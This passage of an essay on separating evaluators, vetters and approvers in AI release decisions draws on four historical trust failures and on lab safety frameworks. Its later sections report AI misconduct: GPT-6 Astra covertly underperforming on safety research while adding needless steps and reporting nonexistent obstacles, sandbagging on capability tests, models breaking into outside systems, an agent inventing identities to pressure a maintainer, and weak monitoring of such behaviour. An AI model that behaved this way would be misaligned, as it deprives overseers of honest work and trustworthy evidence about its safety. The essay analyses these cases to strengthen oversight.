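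The third reason, responsibility, applies fully, however manipulative the AI is. Hughes wrote that the duty to decide is "not an impersonal obligation". If the evaluators only advise, the vetter only edits and the key holders only sign, a laboratory could release a dangerous model without anyone having judged it safe. Courts have found this part of the principle hard to enforce. The Secretary testified that he had read parts of the bulky record and the brokers' briefs, and in 1941 the Supreme Court held that nobody should have questioned him about how he reached his decision. A laboratory can ask its key holders how they reached theirs, and could require written answers before the release.

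Evidence is harder to separate from argument for an AI than it was for the brokers, whose accounts existed apart from anything their lawyers wrote. Much of the evidence about a model is its own words. If an evaluator asks a model what it would do with an internet connection, the answer is a test result, but the model can also use it to make a good impression. The vetter can turn a thousand such answers into scores, but the key holders would then depend on whoever did the scoring. If they instead read twenty answers that the vetter had picked at random, they could judge some of the evidence themselves and would still see much less of the AI's writing than the evaluators had.

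## Four cases in which a chain of trust failed

When a chain of trust fails badly, an inquiry sometimes establishes who knew what at each step. There are detailed accounts of an informant who misled the US government, a space shuttle launched despite engineers' warnings, a bank robbery in Belfast, and a secret flaw in widely used software. These accounts let us examine who dealt with the source, who vetted the information, who decided, what changed along the way, and which safeguard people wrongly assumed would work.

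### Curveball's claims and the doubts about them

In November 1999, an Iraqi chemical engineer flew to Munich and applied for asylum. He later told German intelligence officers that he had helped equip trucks to make biological weapons for Saddam Hussein's government. American officials gave him the code name Curveball. In February 2003, weeks before the invasion of Iraq, US Secretary of State Colin Powell used his story, which was false, in a speech to the United Nations Security Council. The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq traces how the story reached Powell.

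The Germans questioned Curveball and would not let American officers interview him, saying he refused to speak to Americans. They sent their results to Defense HUMINT, a Pentagon service that collects information from human sources. It circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Analysts at a CIA centre for weapons intelligence then judged whether to believe the reports. Powell and other leaders saw the analysts' conclusions.

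Defense HUMINT did not vet Curveball. One of its officials told the commission that the service was only a "conduit" and that validating a source was the analysts' job. The analysts could check whether the story made sense. They found it detailed and consistent with what they already suspected, and American contractors replicated the design he described and found that it worked. This showed only that such a truck could exist, and a lying chemical engineer could also describe a workable truck. If honest informants pass such a test 90% of the time and skilled liars pass it 70% of the time, passing it should raise confidence in a source only from 50% to 56%.

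Even so, the main intelligence estimate of October 2002 called Curveball "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his reports were technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would take the word to mean that he was reliable. The estimate also attributed the claims about mobile factories to several sources. Two of the others had supplied only one report each, and Defense HUMINT had already declared a third a fabricator. Key holders need to know how many separate sources a claim has and exactly what the vetter checked.

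The claims may also have grown stronger as people passed them on. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* reports that the Germans interviewed Curveball in a mixture of languages and wrote summaries in German, which Americans translated back into English and summarised again. Powell told the UN that an eyewitness had been present when an accident with biological agents killed 12 technicians. German officials told the newspaper that Curveball had only heard rumours of an accident. The commission reports that he claimed to have been there, so either his account changed as people passed it on or the Germans later played down what he had told them.

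Doubts about Curveball travelled much less well.

| When | Who told whom | What they said about Curveball |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2002 | A German official to the chief of a CIA division, over lunch | He was "crazy" and might be a fabricator |
| December 2002 | One of the division's managers to senior colleagues, by email | He had some access to the facts but had been "embellishing, a bit" |
| December 2002 | An assistant to the CIA's deputy director, in a memo for briefing him | Intelligence agencies had judged him credible after "an exhaustive review", though questions remained |
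| Around the end of January 2003 | The division chief to the same assistant, by email | The Germans could not vouch for his information |
| February 2003 | CIA leaders to Powell | Apparently nothing about the doubts |

The commission concluded that criticism of Curveball became less pointed when it was written down and as it moved up through the CIA. The division chief said he had personally warned both the deputy director and the director, but both men's accounts differ from his, so it is unclear what the two men were told.

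The January email was blunt enough to keep the claims out of the speech, but it went to an assistant who considered one of the weapons analysts the "master" of the case and relied on her for answers. The deputy director also asked her about Curveball, and she strongly assured him that the reporting was credible. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it asked a persuaded evaluator whether the AI was trustworthy. A key holder with doubts should take them to someone who has not already vouched for the source.

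Each side also assumed that the other had better evidence. The division chief at first thought the German warning was "no big deal", because he could not imagine that the government had so little other evidence. German officials told the Los Angeles Times that their American colleagues kept assuring them that three or four sources supported the story.

Expressing doubt could also harm an analyst's career. Carnegie Endowment (2005) recounts the commission's finding that one CIA analyst concluded Curveball was lying and, in late 2003, was accused by an office director of "making waves". The analyst had to leave the weapons centre. This happened after the invasion, so it cannot explain the earlier silence, but it would have discouraged others from raising doubts later.

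Part of the Curveball case is evidence against keeping decision makers away from a source. The only American to meet Curveball before the war came away worried, because Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, they showed him satellite images of a wall that would have blocked the trucks' route, and he could not explain it. The analysts who trusted him had mostly read reports, which left out his behaviour.

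A capable AI would probably reveal much less in person than Curveball did. The most damaging question was based on the satellite images, not on anyone's impression of him. Analysts had known about the wall since 2001 and had suggested it might be a temporary structure built to deceive them. Powell could have learned about the wall without meeting Curveball.

The commission acknowledged that hindsight makes such clues look more obvious than they were. It blamed the mistake mainly on a strong existing belief that Iraq had these weapons, which made a single source seem sufficient. Curveball apparently wanted only permission to stay in Germany, yet he helped persuade leaders he never met. An AI trying to reach the key holders could choose its claims more carefully than he did.

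### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned that the seals might not work properly in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who decided to launch did not know about this warning. The commission thought they would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts.

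NASA relied on a review with four levels. Contractors certified in writing that their equipment was ready, project managers at NASA's centres reviewed the certificates, and the results went to the shuttle programme manager and then to the head of space flight. NASA also told everyone involved to report any new problem before the launch.

The forecast for launch time was 26°F, and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F. In a conference call with NASA that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering recommended waiting until the O-rings would be at least that warm. One NASA manager said he was appalled. Another, Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, disputed Thiokol's reasoning.

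Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told the vice president to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided among themselves. When they rejoined the call, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

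The evidence was uncertain. The most soot had leaked past the seals on the coldest flight, but some had also leaked on a flight in warm weather, and the engineer who argued hardest for waiting could not quantify the danger. The burden of proof shifted that night. The vice president testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its rockets were ready to fly, but had found itself trying to prove that they would fail.

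The manager who was appalled had also said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so Thiokol had something close to a veto even though it had no authority to launch. When its managers changed their recommendation, they gave up that veto, and anyone who saw only the final document could not tell that there had been a disagreement.

Soon after the call, Mulloy and his boss telephoned the shuttle programme manager about the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but they didn't mention the O-rings. At about five in the morning, they told the director of their NASA centre that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had agreed to launch. The director was outside the chain that approved launches and did not pass this on. Four senior officials, including the launch director and the head of space flight, later testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

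Mulloy said in his defence that managers at his level settled many problems without telling the people above them, and that the launch broke no written rule about seal temperature. He had a point, because senior officials could not have read every technical argument. But this practice meant that the managers who had just argued for launching also decided whether anyone else needed to hear about the argument.

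A laboratory could replace that discretion with a fixed rule. Whenever a recommendation changes from "do not release" to "release", the key holders would receive both versions and the names of anyone who still objects. Someone should also ask each evaluator individually whether they object. On the conference call, engineers who had disagreed all evening stayed silent when the group was asked for objections.

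The top officials had also missed earlier signs. Since 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after damage on an earlier flight, Mulloy placed a formal restriction on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. Separation of duties is meant to prevent one person from holding both powers. Officials at the two highest levels did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

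The same commission, in its chapter on the accident's history, found that NASA had played down the joint's growing problems in management briefings. Booster project staff did not classify O-ring damage as an anomaly, so the anomaly reporting system never picked it up. The readiness papers for Challenger's last flight were several inches thick and didn't mention the problem. A longer summary does not help key holders if its writers have already classified the danger as normal.

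### Two key holders in Belfast

The robbers of the Northern Bank in Belfast went directly to the people who could open the vault, so they didn't need to get a message through a chain. On Sunday 19 December 2004, armed men took over the homes of two bank employees. They held the families hostage and sent the two men to work the next day as usual. That evening, the robbers loaded a van with cash at the bank, drove it away and came back for a second load.

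The robbers took about £26.5 million. The Independent Monitoring Commission (2005), which reported to the British and Irish governments on paramilitary groups, concluded that the Provisional IRA had carried out the robbery after long planning. The IRA denied it. According to AP, police did not learn of the robbery until three hours after the robbers left.

A former Scotland Yard commander told AP that the gang had probably chosen these two men because the vault had two combinations and nobody knew both. If so, dividing the combinations forced the gang to seize two households instead of one. But the bank did not gain two independent chances that someone would refuse, because both men faced the same threat from the same people at the same time.

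Nobody could vet what the two men did, because their colleagues saw them as authorised staff doing their jobs. American prison rules would have stripped the men of their authority because they were hostages, but such a rule works only if someone knows that a person is a hostage. A laboratory could give its key holders a way to signal secretly that somebody is threatening them, but they might not use it for fear of what would happen to their families.

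To carry out this plan, the gang had to know who the key holders were and when they would work together. The prosecution later called this knowledge "an essential prerequisite" for the robbery, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears*. In The Irish Times' *Northern Bank man tells of ordeal*, one of the two men recalled his captors saying "we know everything about you and your family". Prosecutors later accused him of being the inside man and changing the staff rota to help the gang. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank robbery case collapses in Belfast* reports that the evidence about the rota failed and the judge found him not guilty. The trial therefore did not establish how the gang knew so much.

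The bank could have made that knowledge much less useful. If twelve employees had been able to open the vault and the bank had drawn two by lot each afternoon, a gang that seized two households the night before would have had a 1 in 66 chance of holding the right pair. To be certain, it would have needed to hold all twelve households. The former commander estimated that the robbers had used at least four guards for each family, so holding twelve would have taken at least 48 people.

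Drawing lots would help a laboratory less, because an AI can repeat its argument to twelve people with almost no extra effort. But the AI would still have to reach them. If the laboratory drew the names after the evaluators finished their report, neither the AI nor its human supporters would have much time to find out whom to approach.

Keeping the key holders' names secret also protects the key holders. The Independent Monitoring Commission counted the bank's other employees among the victims, because they feared the same thing could happen to their families. A laboratory that publishes the names of the two people who can release a valuable AI exposes them to criminals and foreign governments as well as to the AI.

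### How a contributor to XZ Utils got the keys

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files, and many versions of the Linux operating system include it. For years, an unpaid volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained it. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses emails and code records to reconstruct what followed. In spring 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained that Collin was too slow and should hand the project to someone else. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that the project was an unpaid hobby. By the end of June, he was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer. By December, Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a release.

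The people who complained were probably invented, since many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet. The AI agent in the UK's July 2026 test also invented identities to pressure a maintainer, but that maintainer refused.

In February 2024, Tan added a backdoor, hidden code that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. Tan no longer needed anyone's approval to add code (The Intercept, 2024), so the only remaining check was whether the publishers of each Linux version would accept the new release. Debian, a major publisher, added the release to its least tested version two days later. In March, newly created accounts urged Debian to take the next release as well.

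Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that part of the backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the program's public code, so these publishers could not rely on public review of that code to reveal it. Tan had also signed the releases digitally. As with the codes on a nuclear launch order, the signature showed who had sent the files, not whether it was wise to trust them. A laboratory has a similar problem if it tests one version of a model and releases another. Its key holders should approve one exact version, and someone who did not build it should confirm that the engineers install that version.

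Tan also gained control of the channels through which other people might have reported the attack. From November 2022, bug reports went to both Collin and Tan, and in 2023 Tan changed the settings of an automated testing service so that it reported bugs to Tan. When the backdoor caused errors in another company's Linux versions in March 2024, Tan published a misleading fix, then quietly changed the backdoor to stop the errors.

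Andres Freund, a programmer who says he is not a security researcher, found the backdoor because logins on his test system were using too much computing power. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He investigated and published a warning on 29 March 2024. By then, the backdoor had reached some test versions of Linux and one continuously updated version, but apparently nobody had exploited it yet, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*.

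This was partly luck, but Linux publishers usually try new software in test versions before giving it to most users, which left about a month for someone to notice a problem. Freund also measured what the program did instead of relying on Tan's explanation of it. A laboratory could copy both practices by releasing an AI to a few users first and having people who never talk with it monitor what it does.

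Collin kept his own access throughout, but he and Tan each held a key and could publish a release alone. Giving Tan a key therefore added a second person who could publish a bad release. If the project had required both to approve each release, Tan would have had to get the backdoor past Collin, who might have missed it or trusted Tan too much to look closely. Writing as Larhzu (2024) in *xz backdoor*, however, Collin says that only he had access to the project's main website, and he was able to move the project back there afterwards.

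As in the bureaucratic gatekeeper's game, an AI could gain power through a series of small permissions. Overworked engineers might first let it suggest changes to the laboratory's software, then make routine changes itself, then handle security alerts. A laboratory should therefore require the key holders' consent, as it would for a release, before letting an AI approve changes or receive complaints about its own work.

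### Four different mechanisms

| Case | Who dealt with the source | Who vetted | Who decided | What changed on the way | Safeguard people relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball | German officers | CIA analysts, mainly for plausibility | US leaders | Certainty grew and doubts disappeared | Several agencies' judgement |
| Challenger | Thiokol's engineers, who had the test data | Managers at Thiokol and NASA | Senior NASA officials | A correct warning disappeared | Written approval at four levels |
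| Northern Bank | The two key holders, under threat | Nobody | The robbers, through the key holders | Nothing, because no report was needed | Two people with different combinations |
| XZ Utils | Collin | Nobody, once Tan could publish | Tan, then Linux publishers | The source gained the power to release | Public code and signed releases |

No single remedy would have prevented all four failures, and a remedy for one could make another more likely. Stricter vetting might have stopped Curveball's claims, but a vetter who insisted on firm numbers would also have rejected the Thiokol engineers' warning. If every engineer knows who the key holders are, dissenters can reach them more easily, but the key holders are also easier to kidnap. A laboratory could avoid this risk with a mailbox that forwards objections to the key holders without revealing their names.

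The conflict over vetting is harder to resolve, but the two American inquiries suggest a way. Both found that people had reversed the burden of proof. Intelligence analysts came to require evidence that Iraq did not have banned weapons, and Thiokol's managers tried to prove that their rocket would fail. A vetter should demand strong evidence for claims that favour a drastic step, such as a war, a launch or a release, and accept weaker evidence for claims that favour waiting, even though this would delay some safe releases.

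These cases are well known because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often chains of trust fail. Nobody appoints a commission to study the successes, such as a vetter throwing away an unreliable informant's reports or a software volunteer turning down a suspicious helper.

A chain of trust can fail without causing a disaster. NASA launched six shuttle flights after waiving the restriction on the boosters without the top officials' knowledge, and all six returned. Someone who counted only accidents would record those flights as successes, even though the chain had already stopped passing necessary information to those officials.

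The cases also can't show whether a single decision maker would have done better. If Powell had met Curveball, he might have doubted him or found him convincing. To find out, researchers would need to choose cases without knowing how they ended. For example, they could take every launch that a contractor initially advised delaying and count how often that advice reached the person who decided.

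## How AI developers separate testing a model from releasing it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a document that lists the dangers the company tests new models for and sets out who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under all three, the people who run the tests do not make the final decision.

### Who tests and who approves

At OpenAI, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy the model, as OpenAI explained when it updated its rules in April 2025. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. When OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May 2026 to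 meet new legal requirements, it said the older one was still the foundation of its approach.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, staff specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Other employees, and usually some trusted outsiders, comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case rests largely on the argument that other developers' models make the danger unavoidable.

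The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific about who decides. If a model reaches one of the listed levels of dangerous capability, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. The company's appropriate governance body must find the case adequate before the model's general release.

None of the three frameworks bars the executives who approve a release from using the model, so these executives are not key holders in the strict sense. The frameworks divide the labour, which helps guard against haste and ordinary error, but an executive could still talk with a new model, be persuaded by it, and approve its release without breaking a rule.

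One reasonable argument for letting approvers use the model is that they may notice something the reports leave out. Keeping them away from it would also be difficult. Developers use new models internally before selling them, and that internal use is itself a release if it widens the model's permissions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company reviews a model before internal use. Any ban on contact would have to begin before that review, and approvers would have to give up a tool their colleagues use all day.

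The frameworks treat manipulation mainly as something a model might do to the public. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped classing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. But that September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of dangerous capabilities. A test of whether a model can change voters' minds could also indicate how well it might persuade an executive, but neither company's framework uses the result to decide who may talk with the model.

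### Locks on the weights and rules that change

Anthropic's closest equivalent to a two-person lock protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In October 2024, Anthropic outlined plans to require engineers who wanted access to the weights to have a hardware key, a stated reason and another employee's approval. That would make it harder for a single engineer persuaded by a model to copy it to an outside computer. But the plans were not binding, and in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, who could include an engineer who sided with a model, from the threats its security standard had to withstand.

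Anthropic's current policy includes a much stronger recommendation for models that can automate most AI research. Developers of such models should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not do catastrophic harm. They would probably need controls that bind everyone, including the chief executive. Such controls would come close to the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to doing it alone.

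The people bound by the rules can also propose changing them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside checks. In April 2026, for example, the trust gained the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. AI also changes quickly enough to make old rules obsolete. But Schelling's negotiators gained their strength from limits they could not easily revise, whereas an approver who sincerely believes a rule is holding back a safe model has a legitimate way to get it changed.

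### Summaries for approvers and for the public

A Risk Report is a vetted summary in the sense used here, although its readers can also see the model. A system card, in which a developer describes a new model's test results and safeguards at release, is also one. Anthropic's procedure has two features that would have helped in the Challenger case. The approvers receive the internal criticism along with the report, and at least 200 employees see the complete version. If the report left out a serious objection, somebody would have a good chance of noticing.

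External reviewers can embarrass Anthropic and influence its next release, but they have no vote on the current one. The company requires a full external review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. It sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may already have decided whether to release the model.

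METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has acted as such a reviewer. Unlike the vetter in the chemistry laboratory, it examined the argument in Anthropic's February report as well as the facts. In May 2026, it judged that one section did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models that automate research (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to take account of them.

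The next review revealed a gap between the public summary and the private one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate" as a basis for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

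The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reader could have checked every sentence in the public report, found no mistakes, and still overestimated the monitoring.

Anthropic had a plausible reason to withhold details of what the monitors miss, because those details would help attackers and future models might learn from them. But examples of failure are more dangerous to publish than examples of success, so a company that removes only dangerous material will still tend to make its safeguards look better than they are. A reviewer who has seen everything can partly correct this by publishing an overall judgement without the details, as METR did.

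Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers know this only because METR disclosed it, and if Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public might never have heard of the problem with the monitoring.

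METR had much deeper access for its next assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether any conclusion depended heavily on the missing material. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the AI newsletter thezvi, reports that METR disclosed redactions to some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers still could not check those conclusions, but they knew what kind of evidence was missing, whereas the key holders in the chemistry laboratory did not know about the deleted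 warning.

The people who write these summaries can have doubts of their own. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, including the system card for its GPT-6 Astra model. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi recounts that Robinson resigned in 2026 and wrote publicly that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Robinson thought that better rules would not be enough without a change of culture. Readers cannot tell from a system card whether its lead author would have released the model, so key holders should ask the author directly.

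### Models that help to evaluate themselves

Evaluators are supposed to separate an AI from the people who decide whether to release it, which becomes difficult if the AI does some of the evaluators' work. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that staff had used the model extensively to debug its evaluation software, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company noted that a misaligned model could use this role to influence the tests meant to measure it.

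Anthropic also had a model check 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from tests of Opus 4.6's dangerous capabilities for refusals and for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi objects that this check relies on a model that is hiding its abilities to mention this in its visible reasoning. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever mentioning it. That may be true today, but it is a poor assumption for a more capable model. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that the company has since said a model might underperform to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

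Developers use AI for this work partly because there is too much for people to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. A first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts that METR had requested, before METR had read any.

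The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the search would have found a fifth. A reviewer that catches half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic could get a better estimate by planting artificial incidents among the transcripts. If it planted 59 and Claude found them all, the company could be 95% confident that Claude catches more than 95% of incidents like them. This test would be less informative for a model that chose to overlook real incidents, because the model might recognise which ones were artificial.

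Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft summary for the August Risk Report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mythos 5 was also one of the main models whose risks the report assessed, and its review began with a note about this conflict of interest.

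Mythos 5 was both the subject of the evaluation and the vetter of the resulting summary. Its warnings are still useful whatever its motives, because no human vetter could compare a long report with a company's messages and code in 24 minutes, and a person could check any particular omission it identified. Its assurance that the draft was fair is much weaker evidence, because a model with something to hide would say the same, and its openness about the conflict of interest doesn't change that.

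A human vetter who shares few of the evaluators' weaknesses adds more protection than a model checking its own evaluation. Whatever misled the evaluators may also mislead the model, or the model may already have information about a fault they missed. Earlier experiments also found that machine-written summaries can distort their sources without any motive, so a model that drafts test reports could distort an evaluation of itself.

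There is now evidence that a model can do safety work badly without anyone noticing at first. OpenAI's researchers saw GPT-6 Astra add needless preliminary steps, abandon solutions that worked and report obstacles that did not exist while helping with safety research. They then gave it matched coding tasks with different descriptions. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task was described as capabilities research and about 10% when it was described as safety research. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. In most of the original sessions, its visible reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitoring did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

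Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Astra may have found the tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them openly. The motive makes little immediate difference to a laboratory that asks a model to help build its tests. Either way, the tests would be worse and the staff would think they had received the model's best work.

Anthropic warns in its policy that models used widely inside a company could manipulate the evidence about their own safety. It recommends that once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts carefully consider whether models could have manipulated key evidence. Developers could start doing this before any threshold requires it. They could have another company's model check the results, have people read a random sample of the raw transcripts, and tell the key holders which parts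 of the report the model under test helped to produce.

### The tester who went to the press

In 2021, Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's responsible AI group, began testing LaMDA, an unreleased system for generating chatbots. His job was to check whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. He talked with it for months about religion, rights and its supposed inner life, and became convinced that it was sentient.

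In April 2022, Lemoine sent Google executives a document arguing that LaMDA was sentient, with excerpts from his conversations with it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, who led the company's responsible innovation work, investigated the claim and rejected it. Google said its ethicists and technologists had found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a good deal of evidence against it. Lemoine also spoke to a representative of a congressional committee and invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, which he later said had asked for one. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules. Within days, the Washington Post published his story, and he put an edited transcript online. Google dismissed him in July.

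LaMDA need not have intended any of this. It was trained to continue conversations plausibly, and Lemoine's questions often suggested the answers. In the published transcript, he told it that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and it agreed. When the Post's reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said this was because she had never treated it like a person, so it told her what she wanted to hear. He was probably right, but the same explanation fits the answers it gave him.

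At Google, an evaluator sincerely changed his mind about LaMDA after months of contact with it, but he did not persuade the people above him or alter how the company treated it. Those managers were not isolated from LaMDA. Agüera y Arcas had talked with it himself, and wrote in *The Economist* that June that he had felt the ground shift under his feet. The case shows that two people can talk with the same system and reach different conclusions about it, but not that separating the roles kept the managers from being persuaded, or that they would have been persuaded if they had talked with it for longer.

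Lemoine then took his case outside the chain, to the public. Google's managers had read his argument alongside their other evidence, but newspaper readers got a dramatic story and could read long passages in LaMDA's own words, including that being switched off would be like death for it. Most experts who commented rejected his claim, and there is no sign that the publicity changed Google's plans. A more persuasive model, or a more sympathetic public, might have produced a campaign that executives found hard to ignore.

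A laboratory cannot safely close this route, because people with sound warnings need it too. Robinson went public with criticism of OpenAI, and Lemoine with his belief about LaMDA, after their companies had not satisfied them. The two cases differed in the content of the claims, but a confidentiality rule applies whether or not a claim is sound. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, and promises not to use contracts to discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. Having an independent reviewer hear an employee's concern and examine the evidence would help more than silencing the employee, whether or not the employee turned out to be right.

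LaMDA reached the public less than a year later, in March 2023, when Google began giving people in the United States and Britain access to Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA. OpenAI's ChatGPT had become hugely popular in the meantime, and competition gave Google a far stronger reason to release a chatbot than anything LaMDA had told Lemoine.

### The model that users wanted back

Outside pressure affected OpenAI more directly. On 7 August 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been available since May 2024. Many users objected immediately. Some had built their work around GPT-4o or preferred its writing, while others described losing a friend or companion. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for paying users. He later acknowledged that people seemed more attached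 to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology, and called the sudden withdrawal a mistake.

GPT-4o could win these supporters without a plan, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, which favours habits that people like. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the usual tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead. The company later said this was the wrong call. OpenAI had given the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, which gave the users real authority over the release, though they had no formal role in it.

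The protest shows how people can influence key holders without changing what they believe about a model, although it did not overturn a safety decision, since OpenAI's reason for withdrawing GPT-4o in August was not that it judged the model unsafe. Suppose a company gains 1 unit by releasing a safe model, loses 9 by releasing an unsafe one, and loses nothing by refusing. It should release a model only if it is more than 90% sure the model is safe. If protests and cancelled subscriptions mean the company loses 1 unit by refusing, the required confidence falls to 80%. If it loses 2, the required confidence falls to 70%, which is how confident the key holders in the earlier example were before they read any report.

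Customers and revenue can put pressure on release decisions even when the evaluators' summary has been vetted. Small, reversible releases can make this pressure worse. A laboratory may release a model to the public planning to withdraw it if problems appear, but by then thousands of people may depend on it. Withdrawing the model is technically as easy as before but much more disruptive.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this time the company did not give way. It had newer models to offer, most people had already switched, and the remaining users had two weeks' notice. A laboratory that wants to be able to withdraw a model should make similar preparations before releasing it. It should also decide in advance which test results or incidents will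 lead to withdrawal, so that the decision does not depend on how many people have come to like the model.
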